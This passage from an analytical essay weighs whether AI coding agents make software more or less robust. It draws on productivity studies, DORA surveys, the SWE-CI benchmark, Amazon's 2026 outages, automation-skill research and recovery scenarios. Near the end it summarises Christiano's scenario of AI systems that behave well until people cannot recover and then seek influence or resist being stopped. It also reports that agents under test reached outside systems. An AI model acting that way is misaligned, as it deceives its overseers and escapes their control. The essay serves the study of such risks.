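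He and colleagues also found that starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but only by about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The older code included a large core dating from 2012. If old code is harder to work on because so many parts depend on each other, this result fits the idea that AI's performance depends on complexity. But the newer code also used more modern languages and tools, and the port of Bun suggests that AI can handle a large old program if it comes with thorough tests.

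### Safer changes and more incidents

The company's experience involves three quantities that people often combine when they say that AI makes software better or worse:

monthly loss = changes per month × defects per change × damage per defect

Here a defect means a change that causes an incident, such as an outage or a batch of wrong payments. The table applies the formula to the bank. Its figures are invented, except for the growth in changes, which matches the growth in pull requests at He and colleagues' company.

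| The bank's situation | Changes a month | Defects per 100 changes | Incidents a month | Damage per incident | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 2 | 4 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| AI halves defects, same number of changes | 200 | 1 | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| AI halves defects, 3.1 times as many changes | 620 | 1 | 6.2 | $10,000 | $62,000 |
| The same, and faster repairs halve the damage | 620 | 1 | 6.2 | $5,000 | $31,000 |
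| The same, but tighter coupling doubles the damage | 620 | 1 | 6.2 | $20,000 | $124,000 |

In the third row, each change causes half as many defects, but the bank makes 3.1 times as many changes, so it has 55% more incidents. To keep incidents from rising, it would have to cut defects per change by 68%. An engineer who looks at individual changes and a customer who counts outages could reach opposite conclusions about the same AI. The rise would not confirm the counterargument, though, because the extra changes might all be small and easy.

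Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company's incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of code changes it merged, so defects per change stayed about level. On its busiest weekdays, Honeycomb went from merging about 30 changes to about 74, and by June 2026 AI was writing more than 80% of its new code. Honeycomb sells tools for monitoring software and benefits when people worry about incidents, but companies have little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

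Spotify's code changes have also multiplied. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth led Spotify to review its quality controls and change how it tests software, monitors it and undoes bad releases. Better testing reduces defects per change, and undoing bad releases faster limits the damage from each defect. Spotify was therefore using part of its gain to improve safety, which we would expect less often under the law of stretched systems.

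Few teams had seen growth on this scale by late 2025. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service that automatically tests and releases software, analysed 28 million runs of its customers' workflows from September 2025. Average daily runs had risen 59% in a year. The top 5% of teams had nearly doubled theirs, but the median team's had risen only 4%. Growth may have spread since then. The Pragmatic Engineer cites data from Linear, a maker of project-tracking software, in which teams that use agents make five times as many pull requests as two years earlier. Agents may not have caused all of that increase, because teams that adopt them may have been growing quickly anyway.

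### What Google's surveys found

Google's DORA research programme has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), its latest annual report, is based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people and also had commercial sponsors. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious interest in finding that AI makes software less stable.

In 2024, DORA found that each 25% increase in AI adoption went with an estimated 7.2% fall in the stability of software releases and a 1.5% fall in the amount of software that teams delivered, according to Encore (2026), a software company. In 2025, DORA found that higher AI adoption went with more output but still with less stable releases. RedMonk (2025), a firm of industry analysts, quotes DORA's interpretation that if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more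 will tend to report less stable releases.

Google Cloud (2025) attributes the result to the volume of changes. AI speeds up coding, and the extra changes cause instability where teams lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. Teams with loosely coupled systems benefit from AI, while those with tightly coupled systems and slow processes benefit little or not at all. This agrees with Perrow's emphasis on coupling and means the same AI model could improve one company's software and destabilise another's.

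The surveys are weaker evidence than their size suggests. They record what people say about their own teams, and teams under pressure to release quickly may both adopt AI sooner and have more failures. The surveys also can't show whether AI-written changes are worse or just more numerous. The company that He and colleagues studied had a steady revert rate, but DORA's respondents work in all kinds of companies, and many of those presumably have weaker tests and smaller budgets. Both results could be right if AI does less harm in well-equipped companies.

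Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he was not surprised to see output improve before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second. If stability eventually catches up, this supports the objection, since the instability would have been temporary while teams learned. But the same pressure will still exist when the next generation of AI arrives, and teams could start the cycle again before stability has caught up.

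Another DORA report in 2026 examined the financial return on AI. According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in the report's model after a company adopts AI. If the company also doubled its changes from 100 to 200 a month, its monthly failures would rise from five to 12.

The post also gives two much more alarming figures, a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a nearly 60% rise in monthly incidents. If both described the same companies, pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but the post says that teams were completing more work. The figures may come from different groups of companies, and it would be unwise to rely on either.

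Vendors' counts of faults in AI-written code need similar caution. *SWE-CI Benchmark*, an online review of such research, cites a count by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. CodeRabbit found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in 320 that AI had helped to write, and 6.45 in 150 written by people alone. These issues include untidy formatting and hard-to-read code as well as real errors, and CodeRabbit had to guess from indirect signs which pull requests involved AI. It also has a commercial reason to find many faults. The count is therefore weak evidence that AI-written code had more faults in late 2025, and almost no evidence about outages.

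### Agents that look after the same code for months

Company records mix the effects of better models with those of heavier use, larger code changes and new habits. A benchmark can hold the work fixed and vary only the model. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 models from eight developers. The researchers are from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

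The study used 100 pairs of old and later versions of real open-source programs, separated on average by 233 days and 71 recorded changes. The agents started from the old version and had to make it behave like the later one.

1. A program runs the later version's tests on the current code and records which ones fail.
2. An agent acting as architect studies the failures and writes down at most five urgent requirements.
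3. A second agent, acting as programmer, changes the code to meet them.
4. The tests run again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

Each round builds on the agents' own earlier work, so a careless repair in round 3 can cause trouble in round 12. The main score gives more weight to later rounds:

score = Σ γ^i · a_i / Σ γ^i

Here *a_i* is the share of the gap between the two versions that the agents have closed by round *i*. It is negative if they have broken more than they have fixed. When *γ* is above 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose one agent closes 60% of the gap in the first of three rounds and then makes no progress, while another has closed 20% after the first round, 60% after the second and 100% after the third. Both score 0.6 when *γ* is 1. When *γ* is 2, the first scores 0.6 and the second scores 0.77.

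Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same developer, and models released in 2026 made especially large gains. Since all the models faced the same 100 tasks, this is strong evidence that AI gets better at maintaining a fixed program as it grows more capable.

Chen and colleagues also counted regressions, in which a change breaks something that used to work. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, avoided them in more than half. *SWE-CI Benchmark* reports 51% for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 76% for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The share of tasks with at least one regression therefore halved in about three months, from 49% to 24%.

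That improvement would soon disappear if people responded to it by making more changes. If the chance of a regression is the same in every round, Opus 4.6 could work through about two and a half times as many rounds as Opus 4.5 before its chance of causing no regressions fell to the same 51%. The company in He and colleagues' study increased its number of changes by more than that, though over a longer period.

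The benchmark probably exaggerates how often agents break things in practice, because the programmer agent isn't allowed to run tests. A coding agent would normally use them to catch its own mistakes before finishing a round. On the other hand, the benchmark's tests specify exactly what the finished program should do, and few real projects have such a complete specification in advance. The benchmark also measures reliability more than robustness.

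For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents solve the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, which would fit the idea that failure depends on complexity relative to skill. But 12 of 20 is close enough to half that it could easily be chance.

More worryingly, on tasks that the agents completed, all 20 models did worse than the original human programmers on an index of how easy code is to maintain, which penalises complicated logic. Fifteen of the 20 did better than the humans on a check of surface style, such as line length and naming. An agent can therefore pass the current tests with code that looks tidy but is harder to change later. A company that hands over years of maintenance to agents could accumulate complexity that makes the work harder, even if it never attempts anything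 more ambitious. The operator model leaves out this effect.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Surveys and benchmarks rarely cover large failures. The most discussed outages that AI-assisted engineering may have caused were at Amazon's shopping site in early March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several serious outages in a single week. In one that lasted six hours, millions of customers couldn't check out, open their accounts or see prices.

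The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the newspaper's account, someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* adds that, in the newspaper's account, Amazon lacked established safeguards for using generative AI, so single mistakes had far-reaching effects.

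Amazon disputes this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune that AWS was not involved in the incidents and that the meeting was a regular weekly one.

In a later version of its statement, Amazon says the cause of that one incident was "unrelated to AI". It blames an engineering team's mistake, which Amazon's systems allowed to have a broader effect than it should have had. The two versions aren't strictly contradictory, since a person did make the change. But if the engineer acted on false advice from an agent, it seems wrong to call the cause unrelated to AI. Counting only failures caused by AI-written code would miss those that happen when people act on what AI tells them.

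Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Amazon has said that it sees no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has published no data that would let anyone check, according to *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, a summary of reporting by The Register. The deleted line is evidence that somebody at Amazon suspected a pattern, but the suspicion may have been wrong, and a colleague may have removed the line for that reason. Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims.

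Both sides agree that a mistake spread too far because a safeguard was missing. In the formula, that affects damage per defect, which would have been high whoever had made the mistake. Amazon gave a similar explanation for a smaller AWS disruption in December 2025, which the Financial Times had linked to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. In a reply quoted by GeekWire, Amazon said that misconfigured permissions were to blame and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. That may be true of each incident, but if AI lets engineers make three times as many changes, they will also rely on those permissions three times as often.

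A handful of famous outages is a poor guide to the trend. Journalists now look for an AI connection more than they did in 2023, and companies have reasons to deny one. Large sites also failed long before anyone used AI to write code.

### What these records leave out

None of this evidence involves superhuman AI engineers. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, and *SWE-CI* tested models of a similar age, so a defender of the objection can accept every bad result above and attribute it to mediocre AI. The best results only partly support the objection, because they concern ordinary defects. The flaw behind the DynamoDB outage needed an unusual delay to trigger it, so counting reverts in the weeks before would not have revealed it.

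It is also hard to find an organisation whose records isolate the effect of better models. He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after each of the three Anthropic model releases during their study. They found jumps, but also an equally large one in August 2025, when no new model had appeared. AI use was climbing so steeply throughout the company that any date would have looked like a turning point. The company's records also didn't show which model each developer was using. So even this unusually good data set can't establish how more capable models affected output, let alone failures in unusual conditions.

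### A study that could separate the two arguments

A better study would have to vary the AI's capability independently of the freedom to extend the work. For example, a group of companies could enroll 100 of their software services, such as payment or booking systems, for three years.

1. The researchers pick 50 services at random whose functions must stay the same. Agents may repair and maintain them but not extend them. The owners of the other 50 may extend them as they like.
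2. Whenever a new model comes out, each service switches to it on a random date within the following year. At any time, some services use the old model and others the new one, so a general rise in AI use can't pass for an effect of the model.
3. Independent engineers regularly estimate how long a skilled team would need to rebuild each service, as a measure of its complexity.
4. The researchers count changes, incidents and the cost of each incident separately.
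5. Every six months, an outside team subjects a copy of each service to disturbances that its builders have never seen, such as a duplicated backlog or a supplier that sends dates in a new format.

The last step is necessary because serious failures are too rare to compare directly. If each service failed badly once in ten years, the 50 fixed services would have about 15 such failures during the study. Even if older models were used for half of that time and the newer ones halved the failure rate, the researchers would expect seven or eight failures with the older models and about four with the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disturbing each of the 50 copies 40 times would give them 2,000 trials per round.

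The two arguments, and the third view that robustness improves only when developers work on it directly, predict different results:

| If this view is right | Services that stay the same | Services that owners may extend |
|---|---|---|
| Better engineers will fix it | Fewer failures under disturbance with each new model | Fewer failures here too |
| Better engineers get harder work | Fewer failures | About as many failures as before, because the services grow more complex |
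| Robustness needs direct work | Fewer ordinary incidents, but about as many failures under disturbance | The same pattern |

If the counterargument is wrong, the complexity estimates would also show which premise failed. The premise about delegation is false if owners extended their services more slowly than the models improved. If the services instead grew as fast as the models' abilities and still became more robust, the false premise is that failure depends on complexity relative to skill.

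Few companies would agree to keep an older model for months when rivals have a newer one, or to forbid useful extensions to a service for three years. They might accept a delay of a few weeks, and many already have services that nobody wants to extend, but if those were chosen, the selection would no longer be random.

Researchers could run part of the study in a laboratory much sooner. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has agents build on their own code over a series of steps. About half of its 69 tasks start from an existing program, and the rest start from little or nothing. The agents typically spent 45 minutes on each later step. Researchers could give successive models the same projects, then give the stronger models more ambitious ones, and disturb all the finished programs in the same way. This would test whether failure depends on complexity relative to skill, though it would not show how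 much harder the work becomes when managers, competitors and customers decide what to ask for.

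## Damage and recovery when people can no longer take over

Nobody can tell from a count of incidents how long a service will stay down when something serious goes wrong. Yet the damage depends heavily on that:

damage = loss per hour × hours until the service works again

Suppose the bank's payment software fails badly once in ten years, every hour without payments costs $1 million, and the staff restore the service in six hours. The expected loss is $600,000 a year. Better AI then reduces such failures to once in fifty years, but the staff no longer understand the software and need ten days to restore it. Each failure now costs $240 million, and the expected loss is $4.8 million a year, eight times as much.

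The real increase could be larger, because an hour without payments probably does more damage on the tenth day than on the first morning. Customers can put off a purchase until the afternoon, but within ten days employers miss a payday and small firms run out of cash.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation of how staff lose the ability to take over. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

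1. Designers regard human operators as inefficient and unreliable, so they automate every task they can. The operators keep whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.
2. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long time spent only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.
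3. Operators who only watch also know less about the current state of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in an emergency gets no such time.
4. Operators usually have to take over because something is wrong, which is when the work demands more skill than usual.

Automation therefore removes the easy work that kept people in practice for the hard work.

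Monitoring an automated system is difficult too. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person checking those decisions has no good way to tell which surprising ones are mistakes.

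Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the most spending on training.

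Her paper draws on earlier studies but doesn't measure how often failed takeovers cause accidents. Flying became safer for decades while cockpits became more automated, so the harm from lost practice doesn't always outweigh the benefits of automation. But regulators require airlines to give their pilots regular simulator training, much as she recommended. Few companies do anything similar for the people who maintain their software.

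### What people learn when AI does the work

Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Researchers can test this part of her argument fairly quickly, because checking whether beginners learn a skill takes less time than waiting to see whether experts lose it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research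 shows*. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is what a person would have to do after taking over from an agent. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

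Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants let it write everything and averaged 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, averaged 65%, and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener to learn.

The experiment covers at most 35 minutes of learning, so it can't show whether experienced engineers lose old skills over years. It also used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning even more, because users don't have to think about what to ask at each step.

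Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained after a week. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI use lowered later performance without AI, enough to move an average person to about the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Similarly, in the 211-person experiment, those who had asked for explanations gained most.

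Employers may not notice this loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without any. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so AI didn't necessarily cause the difference. Either way, judging people by their results with AI would have overestimated what they could do alone. The bank would make the same mistake if it judged its emergency staff by their everyday work with agents.

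People can evidently use AI to learn, but a bank that hands its maintenance to AI agents has little commercial reason to pay engineers to do the same work slowly for practice.

### How a fallback disappears

A fallback can disappear even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose the bank has 40 engineers who could run its payments by hand and would need 12 of them in an emergency. If a tenth of them leave each year and the bank trains no replacements, it will have only 11 after 12 years. Payments may run perfectly throughout, so nobody could tell from the usual figures that the fallback had gone.

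In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the AI laboratory at the Spanish bank Santander, propose a way to notice the loss in advance. They argue that AI systems tend to fail together in unfamiliar conditions, while people fail in different ways, so an organisation that removes its people becomes brittle in those conditions. Their method scores each job from 0 to 1 on several risks, including the loss of undocumented know-how and the loss of resilience. If either of these scores reaches 0.70, a person keeps the job. The method also gives a warning when AI does at least 80% of a process, measured by working time, unless regulations require a person to take part.

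The default settings reflect both sides of the debate. The researchers assume that the risk from lost know-how rises by 0.03 a year, as AI handles the routine cases, and that the risk to resilience falls by 0.02 a year, as AI becomes more reliable. These figures don't represent Santander's official policy.

The 80% warning could also miss what matters in an emergency. Deciding to halt all payments might take two minutes, so it would hardly count in a measure based on working time. And Bainbridge's argument implies that someone legally required to watch a process may still be unable to take it over.

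### A failure too large to recover from

If many organisations lose their fallbacks while relying on similar AI systems, one shock could disable all of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this danger in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*.

1. Automated systems take over more and more of the economy. Some fail badly from time to time, but nobody can tell how large the overall danger is, and reducing it may be expensive.
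2. Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover if many of these systems failed together.
3. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack exposes a few systems to conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail.
4. Their failures make conditions even stranger for other systems, which then fail too. Frightened people make the situation worse.

Christiano thought unaided people could hardly withstand such a failure without a large and probably expensive effort to rely less on brittle machines. He also noted that if people prevent small failures well, society might get no medium-sized ones to warn it. Better engineering could therefore make people more confident without making the largest failure less likely.

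However, fragility is only part of his scenario. He feared that training would produce AI systems that seek influence, behave well while that serves them, and stop behaving well once people can no longer recover. He thought this differed from an ordinary accident because these systems would still be there afterwards. The chain of failures could also happen without AI systems seeking influence, but people would then have a better chance of recovering because no AI system would be working against them.

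In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano added that people would eventually be unable to undo the delegation, because the AI systems doing most of the world's work would be much more powerful than people and could stop them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a society could become this dependent without any AI system seeking power. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to companies that don't. Businesses and workers would also invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, so people could lose those skills before AI is ready to take over. A student who expects agents to maintain all payment software by 2035 has little reason to spend years learning how it works, even if agents turn out not to be good enough. The resulting shortage of engineers would push banks to automate sooner.

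Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would reliably prevent this, because countries that keep people in charge of defence or the economy could fall behind those that don't. They worry mainly that economies and governments that no longer need people's work will stop serving people's interests. That could happen even if the automation never broke down. But a society that has stopped teaching people to do the work would also find it harder to recover from a breakdown.

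The argument assumes uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in its critique of such scenarios. A serious automation failure could interrupt that progress. If it happened while many people could still do the work, it might persuade companies to keep employing them, and society would be safer afterwards.

### Letting AI do the repairs

Lost human skills would matter much less if capable AI could also make the repairs. An agent can search millions of log entries in minutes and start work at any hour. A stored copy of a model also doesn't lose skill through lack of practice, so it avoids one of Bainbridge's problems. The bank could even have the agent rehearse thousands of simulated emergencies every night.

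Some repairs require little understanding. If a new release breaks a bank's payment software, an agent can restore the previous version before anyone knows what went wrong. But that works only when the bank's own change caused the failure. If the clearing network changes its date format, the previous version will misread the dates too. Failures of robustness often begin with a change outside the system, so restoring an earlier version often won't fix them.

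The agent then has to diagnose the fault, and if it runs on the model that wrote the software, it may have the same blind spot. Studies have found that even different models often make the same mistakes. Dung and Mai, two researchers on AI alignment, similarly argue that how well a combination of safety techniques works depends on whether the techniques fail independently.

The faults that cause live outages are also unusually hard, because they are the ones that the bank's checks missed. Suppose the agents that write the bank's software introduce 1,000 faults, 30 of which fall in the underlying model's blind spot. Agents running on the same model check the code and catch 960 of the other 970 faults, but none of the 30. So 40 faults reach customers, and three quarters of them are in the blind spot.

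Now suppose a repair agent can fix every fault the model understands and a third of the others, because the symptoms of an outage provide clues that the code alone does not. In a test on all 1,000 faults, it would fix 980 (98%), but it would fix only 20 of the 40 that reach customers (50%).

The table shows how this difference affects the bank at the start of the section. It assumes that the repair agent either succeeds within half an hour or gives up, in which case people need six more hours if they are in practice and 240 if they aren't.

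| Who repairs the software | Years between failures | Average outage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised staff, before automation | 10 | 6 hours | $600,000 |
| Staff out of practice | 50 | 240 hours | $4.8 million |
| AI that fixes 98%, then staff out of practice | 50 | 5.3 hours | $106,000 |
| AI that fixes 50%, then staff out of practice | 50 | 120.5 hours | $2.4 million |
| AI that fixes 50%, then practised staff | 50 | 3.5 hours | $70,000 |

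If the repair agent did as well in live outages as in the test, the reply would succeed, and the bank would be safer than before automation even if its staff were out of practice. If the agent's success rate were 50%, the bank would lose four times as much as before automation unless it kept its staff in practice. Keeping them in practice would then save the bank about $2.3 million a year, not counting wages.

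But if failures became ten times rarer again, the saving would fall to about $230,000 a year, which might not pay for two engineers. A bank that counts only its own losses could then reasonably drop the fallback. If every bank did this and used the same model, none would have practised staff when all their systems failed together. It might be cheaper for the bank to use a repair agent from a different developer, but that agent would help only with mistakes the two models don't share.

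A company that tests repair agents by planting typical faults in its software will therefore overestimate how well they would do in a real outage. A better test would use faults that the same model missed when writing or reviewing the code, and changes in the outside world that nobody had told it about.

Repair agents can also cause damage themselves, because they need permission to change live systems quickly. In 2026, leading AI laboratories disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems, in some cases because test environments were misconfigured. A mistake in a repair agent's permissions could similarly let it spread damage well beyond the fault it was meant to fix. Even simple automatic repairs can go wrong. In the AWS outage of October 2025, a failover meant to protect the service removed working capacity until engineers switched it off. A fallback therefore has to include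 someone who can recognise and stop a harmful repair.

### Recovery without any people

Repair agents run on computers that need electricity, cooling and a network. An ordinary software fault leaves all of these working, but a failure on the scale that Christiano described might not. If the power fails at the data centre, an agent there can't repair anything until somebody restores the power.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss what AI would need to manage entirely without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it has enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain itself and keep growing without any human labour. If everyone died of a plague, such AI could still repair its machines, keep its power plants running, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. In the worst case, AI systems would need most of this capacity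 to recover fully without people, though they would only have to restore what they had before, not grow.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. His middle estimate is 50 years. Lee expects physical obstacles to cause most of the delay, because today's humanoid robots have clumsy hands and no machine is as durable and cheap to maintain as a human body. He thinks building the 100 million or more robots required would take 10 to 20 years even after a good prototype exists. Cotra believes poor judgement limits robots more than their bodies do, so better AI could make them useful much sooner.

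They also disagree about know-how, which matters most for recovery. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that AI will be able to work it out by experiment. The first answer is stronger for daily operation than for recovery, because an AI system trained on the records of a factory that has never stopped may learn very little about restarting it.

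AI could also help people recover long before it becomes self-sufficient. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI directs untrained people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough to support such a system if robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because mines, cables and forests are spread across the world and each needs somebody nearby. A person who has never worked in a power station could help restart one if an AI system told them which switch to turn. Recovery would then require fewer experts but still depend on a working AI system.

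Self-sufficiency wouldn't guarantee recovery either. AI systems that could maintain themselves indefinitely in normal conditions might still all stop at once because of a shared flaw, leaving no working copy to begin repairs. They would then need help from something the flaw had not affected, such as an older or differently built model with its own power supply, or from people who had practised restarting them by hand.
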